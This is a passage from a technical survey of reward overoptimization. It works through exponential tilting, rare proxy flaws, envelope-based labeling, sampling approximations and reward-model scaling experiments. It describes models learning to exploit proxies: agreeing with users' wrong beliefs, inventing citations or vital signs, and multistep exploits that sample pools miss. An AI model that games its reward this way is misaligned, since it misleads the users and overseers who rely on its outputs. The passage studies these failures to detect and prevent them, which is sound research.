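If the proxy reverses for the top 5% of answers and k = 1, gold reward peaks at a KL of 1.35 nats, where it is 0.89 above the base policy's average and proxy reward has risen by 1.64. Gold reward returns to its starting level at 5.4 nats, four times the KL of the peak. If the proxy fails on only one answer in a thousand and k = 1, gold reward still peaks below 5 nats, which is less than the lower of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets.

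If more than a fraction 1/(1 + k) of the base policy's answers are above the cutoff, gold reward falls from the start. With 5% of answers above the cutoff, this requires k > 19.

Converting the scores to percentiles changes the tilt and therefore these results, but it doesn't affect best-of-n. For the 5% cutoff with k = 1, tilting toward the percentile gives a peak gain of about 1.24 at 1.9 nats, while tilting toward the raw score gives 0.89 at 1.35 nats. Best-of-n is close to the percentile tilt, with a peak gain of 1.25 at n = 17, also at 1.9 nats. The percentile tilt and best-of-n both concentrate the scores more tightly than the raw tilt, so more of their answers lie near the cutoff, where gold reward is highest. A hacking threshold measured with best-of-n or percentile scores would therefore be too high for a policy trained on the raw scores of this proxy.

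### A rare flaw

In the cutoff model, one base-policy answer in 20 shows the problem, but real failures can be much rarer. Let the quality q of an answer be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let both rewards equal q unless the answer has a certain flaw. One answer in 10,000 has this flaw, independently of quality, and it adds 5 to the proxy reward and subtracts 10 from the gold reward. An invented but convincing citation might have this effect.

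Under the base policy the proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.99 with gold reward. Under the tilt, the odds of a flaw grow by a factor of exp(5λ), while average quality rises only in proportion to λ:

| λ | KL (nats) | Answers with the flaw | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.07 | 0.66 | 2.0% | 1.17 | 0.86 |
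| 1.5 | 2.11 | 15% | 2.27 | −0.03 |
| 1.84 | 5.6 | 50% | 4.34 | −3.2 |
| 2.62 | 12.3 | 98% | 7.51 | −7.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 100% | 9.00 | −6.0 |

If P is the share of flawed answers, the slope of gold reward with respect to λ is 1 − 50 · P(1 − P), where 1 is the variance of quality and 50 is the product of the flaw's two effects. Gold reward peaks when P reaches 2% and then falls until λ = 2.62. By then almost every answer has the flaw, so the flaw can't spread much further and rising quality lifts gold reward again. This smooth model therefore also turns twice. It doesn't satisfy the condition above, because m rises, falls sharply at scores around 4, and then rises again. The recovery has no practical use, since gold reward returns to the base policy's level only near λ = 10, at a KL divergence of about 59 nats.

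Because P(1 − P) is at most 1/4, gold reward never falls if the amount a flaw adds to the proxy times the amount it subtracts from gold reward is 4 or less, with both measured in standard deviations of quality. For example, a flaw that adds 5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.8 from gold reward slows the improvement without reversing it.

Making the flaw rarer postpones the fall but doesn't prevent it. If the flaw's probability is one in 100,000, the peak moves to λ = 1.53 and 1.3 nats, so making the flaw ten times rarer only doubles the KL at the peak. Gaikwad derives a general rule for a tilted distribution over prompts: the share of a flawed region grows as long as membership in it has a positive covariance with the score. He says that biased feedback makes this covariance positive. In the present model, the covariance is 5 · P(1 − P), which is positive because the flaw raises the score.

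Tests on the base policy would probably not reveal the flaw. A sample of 1,000 labeled answers has a 90% chance of containing no flawed ones, and a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance. In such a sample the proxy matches gold reward perfectly, so HedgeTune would find no threshold. The first-order estimate from joint cumulants does no better, since it puts the peak at λ ≈ 40 even with exact cumulants.

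Best-of-n avoids the flaw up to a much higher KL than the exact tilt does. Its gold reward peaks at about 2.5, near n = 250 and a KL of 4.5 nats, because a flawed answer can be selected only if it is among the n draws. The exact tilt raises proxy reward most efficiently per nat, and in this model it does so partly by making flawed answers more common.

### Looking for rare flaws in the right place

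Once λ reaches 1.84, half of the tilted policy's answers have the flaw, so checking a handful would reveal it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* uses this observation to decide which answers people should label. The developer optimizes against a cheap proxy, such as a language model acting as judge, and can get gold labels for only n answers. The developer uses these labels to correct the proxy before the final optimization.

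The paper proves a bound on the regret, which is the shortfall in the penalized gold objective compared with tilting toward gold reward itself. Write r̂ for the corrected proxy and ρ for the distribution that supplies the labeled answers. Then

regret ≤ (λ/2) · C · Var_ρ(g − r̂)

The coverage factor C measures how badly ρ can underrepresent an answer. It is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a tilted policy to its probability under ρ, taken over all answers and all policies made by tilting the base policy toward a reward on the straight line between r̂ and g. The variance is the corrected proxy's remaining error on the labeled distribution.

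By the shortfall formula, the regret is the KL between the policies tilted toward r̂ and toward g, divided by λ. That KL is an integral of the variance of g − r̂ along the path of tilted policies between the two. Each variance is at most C times the variance under ρ, which gives the bound.

In the rare-flaw model, the error is 15 on flawed answers and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.02 under the base policy and 56 under the tilted policy at λ = 1.84. A proxy can therefore have a small error on the base policy's answers but a large regret.

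The bound can be loose. In one of the paper's simulations, four bad outputs have a combined base probability of 1%. Each has a gold reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 6, while good outputs score 0 on both. At λ = 2, the uncorrected proxy has a regret of 3.3, but the bound with base-policy labels is 48.5. The bound is more useful for choosing ρ than for predicting regret.

Since the gold reward is unknown, nobody can compute C directly. The paper assumes that both g and r̂ lie within a certain distance of the original proxy, and derives the ρ with the smallest worst-case C. This ρ is the envelope distribution, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the highest probability that any reward within that distance would give it after tilting. It is a reweighted version of the policy optimized against the original proxy, with extra weight on answers that this policy rarely gives.

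The extra weight helps when the proxy undervalues typical good answers, because the optimized policy then avoids those answers and the mistake doesn't show up in its samples. When rare bad answers are all overrated by the same amount, labeling the optimized policy's own samples works just as well.

### How many labels the rare-flaw case needs

The paper's theoretical model is simpler than the one above. It has one good output, whose gold and proxy rewards are both 0, and K bad outputs, each with a gold reward of −1 and a proxy reward of γ > 0. The base policy assigns the bad outputs a total probability of ε. No output is better than the good one, so optimizing the uncorrected proxy lowers gold reward from the start. Each label corrects the proxy only for the output it describes.

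The number of labels needed grows as (K/ε) · ln K with base-policy labels, because most of them go to the good output, but only as K · ln K with envelope labels, provided that λ is large enough. No other distribution can improve on the K · ln K rate. For K = 100 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that about 1,540 envelope labels find every bad output with 95% confidence, while 7,100 base-policy labels almost certainly miss some. The gap would be smaller if corrections generalized, for example if labeling one invented citation also lowered the judge's scores for others.

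A test with an exact tilt came close to this prediction. The language model Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and tilting toward its scores at λ = 4 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the base policy, the error rate was still above 33%, but after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy, a ratio of roughly 1/0.031. The researchers could compute the tilt and the envelope exactly because each question had only two possible answers, which is impossible for free-form text.

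The paper also tests free-form text, with a small model writing clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overvalued notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, drawn from either the base policy or the envelope. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the gold scores in place of physicians.

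The untrained model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of notes. Training against the judge corrected with base-policy notes raised this rate to 19.8% and lowered average quality from 0.651 to 0.563. Training against the judge corrected with envelope notes gave a rate of 1.0% and a quality of 0.658. The two trained policies differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150. The envelope policy gained only 0.007 over the untrained model, so the experiment is evidence that the labels prevented harm but doesn't show that they made the notes much better.

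The label counts don't include all the work the method requires. The developer must first train a policy against the flawed proxy, then sample from the envelope by drawing answers from that policy and rejecting some of them. In the paper's numerical settings, the expected number of draws per accepted answer ranged from about 1 to more than 10⁴⁵. Fine-tuning with a modified reward avoids the rejections, but the researchers showed that it works only in small settings where they could list every output. The main simulations also used the gold reward to decide how far from the proxy to search, which a developer couldn't do.

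## Computing the tilted policy from samples and testing it on trained reward models

Experimenters approximate a real language model's tilted policy with answers sampled from the base policy, and the number of samples limits how far along the tilted path they can measure.

### Why the tilt can't be generated token by token

The correct probability for each next token depends on Z, the average of exp(λr) over all the ways the base policy might finish the text. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of possible endings grows exponentially with the remaining length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to write ten more tokens, and computing Z exactly would require scoring each resulting answer with the reward model.

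The calculation is feasible if the base policy and the reward have a short memory. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* assumes each token depends only on the one before it, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighboring pairs of tokens. Z then depends only on the current token and the number of tokens left. It equals 1 at the end of the answer, and each step backward takes one multiplication by a fixed matrix, whose entries are the base policy's transition probabilities times exp(λ · pair score). Real language models and reward models use the entire text, so Z would have to be computed separately for every possible text.

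*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies an even simpler case, in which the tokens are independent and an answer's score is the average of its token scores. Tilting each token separately then gives exactly the same distribution as tilting whole answers. Sampling methods don't have this property. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with a score uniform between 0 and 1. Drawing every token twice and keeping the better one takes 200 token draws and gives an average score of 2/3. Drawing whole answers and keeping the best one would take roughly 250 million answers to reach the same average, because the average of 100 scores is rarely far from 1/2. But a reward model scores finished answers, not individual tokens, so experimenters generally have to draw whole answers.

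### Reweighting a pool of answers

The simplest approximation draws S answers from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and gives answer i the weight

w_i = exp(λr_i) / (exp(λr_1) + … + exp(λr_S))

The weighted average of any quantity f over the pool then estimates its average under the tilted policy, which equals E_π0[f · exp(λr)] divided by E_π0[exp(λr)]. Averages over the pool estimate both expectations. The weights don't include the base policy's probabilities because drawing from the base policy already accounts for them. This method is called self-normalized importance sampling, and it is the kind of reweighting that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. If the pool also has gold scores, it gives estimates of the proxy and gold curves for every λ without more sampling.

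Soft best-of-n uses the same weights to pick one of its n draws at random. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen answer, πn, approaches the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a bound that is equivalent to

KL(πλ‖πn) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(πλ‖π0)/n)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy. In the three-answer example at λ = 1, χ² is 0.725, so ten draws bring πn within 0.07 nats of the tilted policy. The bound is much weaker farther along the path. For normally distributed scores, χ² = exp(2D) − 1, so at 6 nats the bound is small only when n is well above 163,000.

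The paper also claims that the 1/n rate can't be improved, which is wrong. For a base policy that succeeds half of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and λ = 1, the paper's formula gives a KL of 0.107 nats at n = 2 and 0.021 at n = 10. Computing πn directly gives 0.030 and 0.0009, so the true KL falls roughly as 1/n². The lower-bound argument appears to use how much the weights fluctuate between sets of draws, but πn averages over all sets of draws, and most of those fluctuations cancel.

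With a small n, soft best-of-n mostly acts like a weaker tilt. In the three-answer example, soft best-of-4 at λ = 1 has an average reward of 0.612 and a KL of 0.090 nats, while the tilted policy at λ = 1 has an average reward of 0.811 and a KL of 0.252 nats. The tilted policy has a KL of 0.090 nats at λ ≈ 0.64, where its average reward is 0.613. So soft best-of-4 stays almost on the proxy curve, but much closer to the base policy than the tilted policy with the same λ.

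Best-of-Poisson, the method of Khalaf and colleagues that draws one plus a Poisson number of answers and keeps the best, has a single setting, the Poisson mean μ. The chosen answer's percentile is below u only if the guaranteed draw and all the extra draws are below u, which has probability u · exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating gives the density

(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u))

The exponential factor alone gives the policy tilted toward the percentile with λ = μ, and the other factor changes slowly at high percentiles. With μ = 10, the method draws 11 answers on average, and the chosen answer has an average percentile of 0.910 at a KL of 1.41 nats. The tilted policy with the same average percentile has a KL within 0.0001 nats of this. Khalaf and colleagues found the 0.007-nat limit on this gap, mentioned earlier, numerically and only for uniform scores. The method also needs many draws at high KL,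 about 1,100 per answer to reach 6 nats.

### How far a finite pool can reach

The KL divergence of a weighted pool of S answers from equal weights is ln S minus the entropy of the weights. It can't exceed ln S, which it reaches when a single answer has all the weight. For a pool of 8,192 answers the cap is 9.01 nats, however large the KL divergence of the exact tilted policy is.

The estimate deteriorates well before the cap. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of 8,192 answers is then typically about 3.8σ above the mean. The table compares the exact tilt with a pool whose scores lie at their typical positions:

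| KL of the exact tilt | Share of the tilted policy above the pool's best score | Weight on the pool's ten best answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 4% | 14% |
| 4 nats | 17% | 35% |
| 6 nats | 37% | 54% |
| 8 nats | 58% | 68% |

At 8 nats, the average answer from the exact tilt scores 4σ above the mean. The best answer in a typical pool scores lower than that, so no reweighting of the pool can reproduce the tilt's reward. At 6 nats, ten answers account for over half of the estimate. If the pool has gold scores, a few unusually high or low ones among those ten can greatly change the estimated gold reward. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise but doesn't add the high-reward answers that the pools lack.

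The number of samples importance sampling needs grows roughly as exp(D), as it does for best-of-N, but the actual number can be much larger than exp(D), which is about 400 at 6 nats. Under the tilted policy, the logarithm of an answer's weight relative to the base policy has an average of D. For normal scores, its standard deviation is √(2D), or 3.5 at 6 nats. Covering answers one standard deviation above the average therefore takes about exp(9.5), or 13,000, samples.

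Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that the KL computed on a pool, averaged over pools, can exceed the KL of the exact tilt, but by less than ln 2 (0.69 nats). This holds for every pool size and every distribution of scores for which the tilt's KL is finite. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15. They also proved that the KL of soft best-of-n from the base policy never exceeds either the pool average or the KL of the exact tilt. In the three-answer example with four draws and λ = 1, the KL is 0.090 for soft best-of-4, 0.130 for the pool average and 0.252 for the exact tilt.

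These bounds limit only overestimates. The KL computed from a pool of 8,192 answers is at most 9.01 nats, even if the exact tilt has a KL of 20. A plot of gold reward against the pool's KL therefore shows the behavior of the reweighted pool, which can differ from that of the exact tilt without any visible sign.

The pool estimate is still useful for soft best-of-n, because nobody can compute that method's KL exactly for a language model. Phan and colleagues tested the estimate on distributions over eight outcomes, where they could compute the exact answer, and on discretized normal distributions at several KL values. Averaging over 16 pools was enough for a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 closely tracked the expected value.

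In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) had already shown that, for rewards between 0 and R, the KL of soft best-of-N is at most ln(N/(1 + (N − 1)exp(−λR))). Computing this bound requires no samples, but it depends on the reward only through its range, so it approaches λR for large N even if high-scoring answers are already common under the base policy. Phan and colleagues proved that the pool average never exceeds this bound.

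Rare flaws cause a worse problem than an inaccurate KL. If one in 10,000 answers is flawed, as in the previous section, 44% of pools of 8,192 answers contain no flawed answer, and the gold curves estimated from those pools never fall.

### A test with up to 300,000 comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues applied exponential tilting to trained reward models on a fairly large scale. They were testing their limit on gold reward, which scales with the number M of preference comparisons and the KL roughly as

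√min(ln M, D)

They also proved that a policy can reach this scaling, but with an unusual dataset whose M comparisons cover every pair of about √(2M) answers once. If the labels are noiseless, these comparisons rank all the answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the dataset would contain about 775 answers. Real preference datasets, including the one in the experiment, mostly compare different answers each time.

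The gold reward came from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The base policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Aouad and colleagues arranged each prompt's answers into 300 pairs and used the gold model's scores to label the better answer in each. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They repeated the experiment with random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels.

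For the test, the base policy wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues optimized against each proxy in two ways, with best-of-N for N up to 8,192 and with tilted weights on the pool. They recorded the highest average gold gain that each proxy reached at any strength of optimization. In each setting, they fitted a curve of the form a + b · f(M) to the peaks of ten proxies. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) under tilting:

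| Proxy | Labels | f(M) = √(ln M) | f(M) = ln M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | noiseless | 0.989 | below 0.989 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4B | noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 |

Best-of-N gave nearly the same numbers. The abstract's claim of a fit between 97% and 99% holds only for noiseless labels. Fits with noisy labels range from 94.7% to 96.3%.

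The experiment rules out faster growth. A straight line in √M explained at most 80% of the variance, and one in M at most 57%. Using 500 times as much data raised the peak gold reward by far less than a power law such as √M would predict.

The fits barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M because the two are almost linearly related over this range. For points spaced evenly in √(ln M) from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a line in ln M explains 99.8% of the variance in √(ln M). Any difference between the fits would therefore appear only in the third decimal place, where the noise in ten measurements easily hides it. Paired tests found no significant difference for the 0.6B proxies or for the 1.7B proxy with noisy labels under tilting, but they favored √(ln M) for the 4B proxy under tilting (p = 0.002).

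Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from 2 prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The test prompts were always new. The slow growth might therefore reflect the benefit of more varied prompts as much as the benefit of more comparisons, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

The fits test only the height of the peak, and the paper relies on earlier work for the formula's dependence on KL. The fits also don't test the KL at which gold reward peaks, although the paper recommends matching the KL budget to ln(pM), where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. This recommendation is sensitive to p, which nobody knows for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit in the theorem stops rising at 4.1 nats if p is 0.0001 and at 8.7 nats if p is 0.01.

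The pool also limits what the experiment can find. At N = 8,192, best-of-N has a KL of about 8 nats, and the estimate rests on one answer for each of 128 prompts. If the gold score peaked at a higher KL, the plot would show only a curve still rising at its edge. The researchers chose each peak using the gold scores of the test answers, so the peak scores are slightly too high, and a developer without gold scores could not have located the peaks.

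Most importantly, the researchers had gold scores for every answer in the pool, so they computed the tilted gold reward directly from the weighted answers instead of predicting it from score distributions. To predict it, they would need to estimate the distribution of proxy scores and the conditional mean m(r) from one set of answers, then calculate the gold curve for another set or for a trained policy. The pools contain enough data for the easier test, which is predicting the curve for another set of answers.

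### Weak and strong reward models

Aminian and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on how the quality of the proxy affects the best strength of optimization. Olmo-2 1B, a small open language model, answered prompts from a dataset designed to provoke unsafe answers, and a language model judge supplied the gold reward. With a weaker reward model, Beaver 7B, best-of-N lost gold reward at large N, and soft best-of-N at a moderate λ lost less. They did not see this decline with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM 8B.

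This fits the model, since a smaller λ moves the policy less toward answers that score well only on the proxy. It doesn't show that softening the choice is better than drawing fewer answers, because both lower the KL. The paper's theory doesn't settle this either. It gives conditions under which soft best-of-N has a lower upper bound on regret than best-of-N, but a lower upper bound doesn't imply lower regret.

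### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Sampling hundreds of answers for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a model to give good answers in a single draw. This is hard even with samples from a nearly optimal policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n answers improved the model only marginally, although the method is valid in theory. The paper's own method also uses the worst of the n answers and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst.

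Reinforcement learning trains a policy toward the tilted policy without samples from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of the penalized objective and lists credit assignment and the variance of sampled rewards among the possible problems. Aminian and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which best-of-N had a higher win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same KL, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found trained policies well below the limiting curve.

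By the shortfall identity, a trained policy q misses the maximum objective by β times its KL from the tilted policy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures this gap from samples with the adjusted reward on which Ziegler and colleagues trained:

R(y) = r(y) − β ln(q(y)/π0(y))

This is constant across answers only under the tilted policy. If q gives every answer some probability, then

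shortfall = β ln E_q[exp(R/β)] − E_q[R]

Computing the right side requires only answers from q, their scores, and their log-probabilities under the two models. The paper turns the condition into a training loss and proves that the shortfall can also be bounded using answers from a different policy.

The check can miss a collapsed policy. In the three-answer example at β = 1, a policy that almost always gives C has an adjusted reward R of −0.996 on that answer. A sample of its answers will show no variation in R and an estimated shortfall of zero, although the true shortfall is about 1.555, because the average of exp(R/β) depends on answers that the policy has almost stopped giving. A diverse set of answers from the base policy would reveal the problem, provided the good answers aren't too rare there.

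The shortfall concerns only the proxy, and it doesn't determine what happens to gold reward. Suppose again that A, B and C have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and gold scores of 0, 1 and −1. The table compares two tilted policies with two policies that miss the optimum:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Tilted, λ = 1.6 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
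| Never gives C | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Never gives B | 0.75 | 0.81 | −0.41 |

The policy that never gives C and the policy that never gives B have the same proxy reward, and both are far below the proxy curve at their KL. But one has much more gold reward than the tilted policy with a similar KL, and the other has much less. So a trained policy's distance below the proxy curve doesn't show whether the gold curve calculated for the exact tilt overestimates or underestimates that policy's gold reward.

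The model's predictions of gold reward could be too high or too low. Training uses only answers that the policy produces, so it can miss a rare exploit that would get most of the weight under the exact tilt. Gold reward would then be higher than the model predicts. Gao and colleagues' policies trained without a KL penalty reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-N, but that comparison doesn't show why.

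Training can also find answers that a pool of base-policy samples is very unlikely to contain. Suppose an exploit takes ten unusual steps, each with a base probability of 0.1. The base policy produces the complete exploit once in 10 billion answers, so the chance that a pool of 8,192 answers includes it is less than one in a million. If the reward model gives a higher score for each additional step, training can make the steps more common one at a time. Once each step has a probability of 0.5, about one answer in 1,000 contains the complete exploit, and training can then reinforce it directly. The exact tilt also favors the exploit if its score is high enough, but an estimate from the pool will miss both the exploit and the resulting loss of gold reward.
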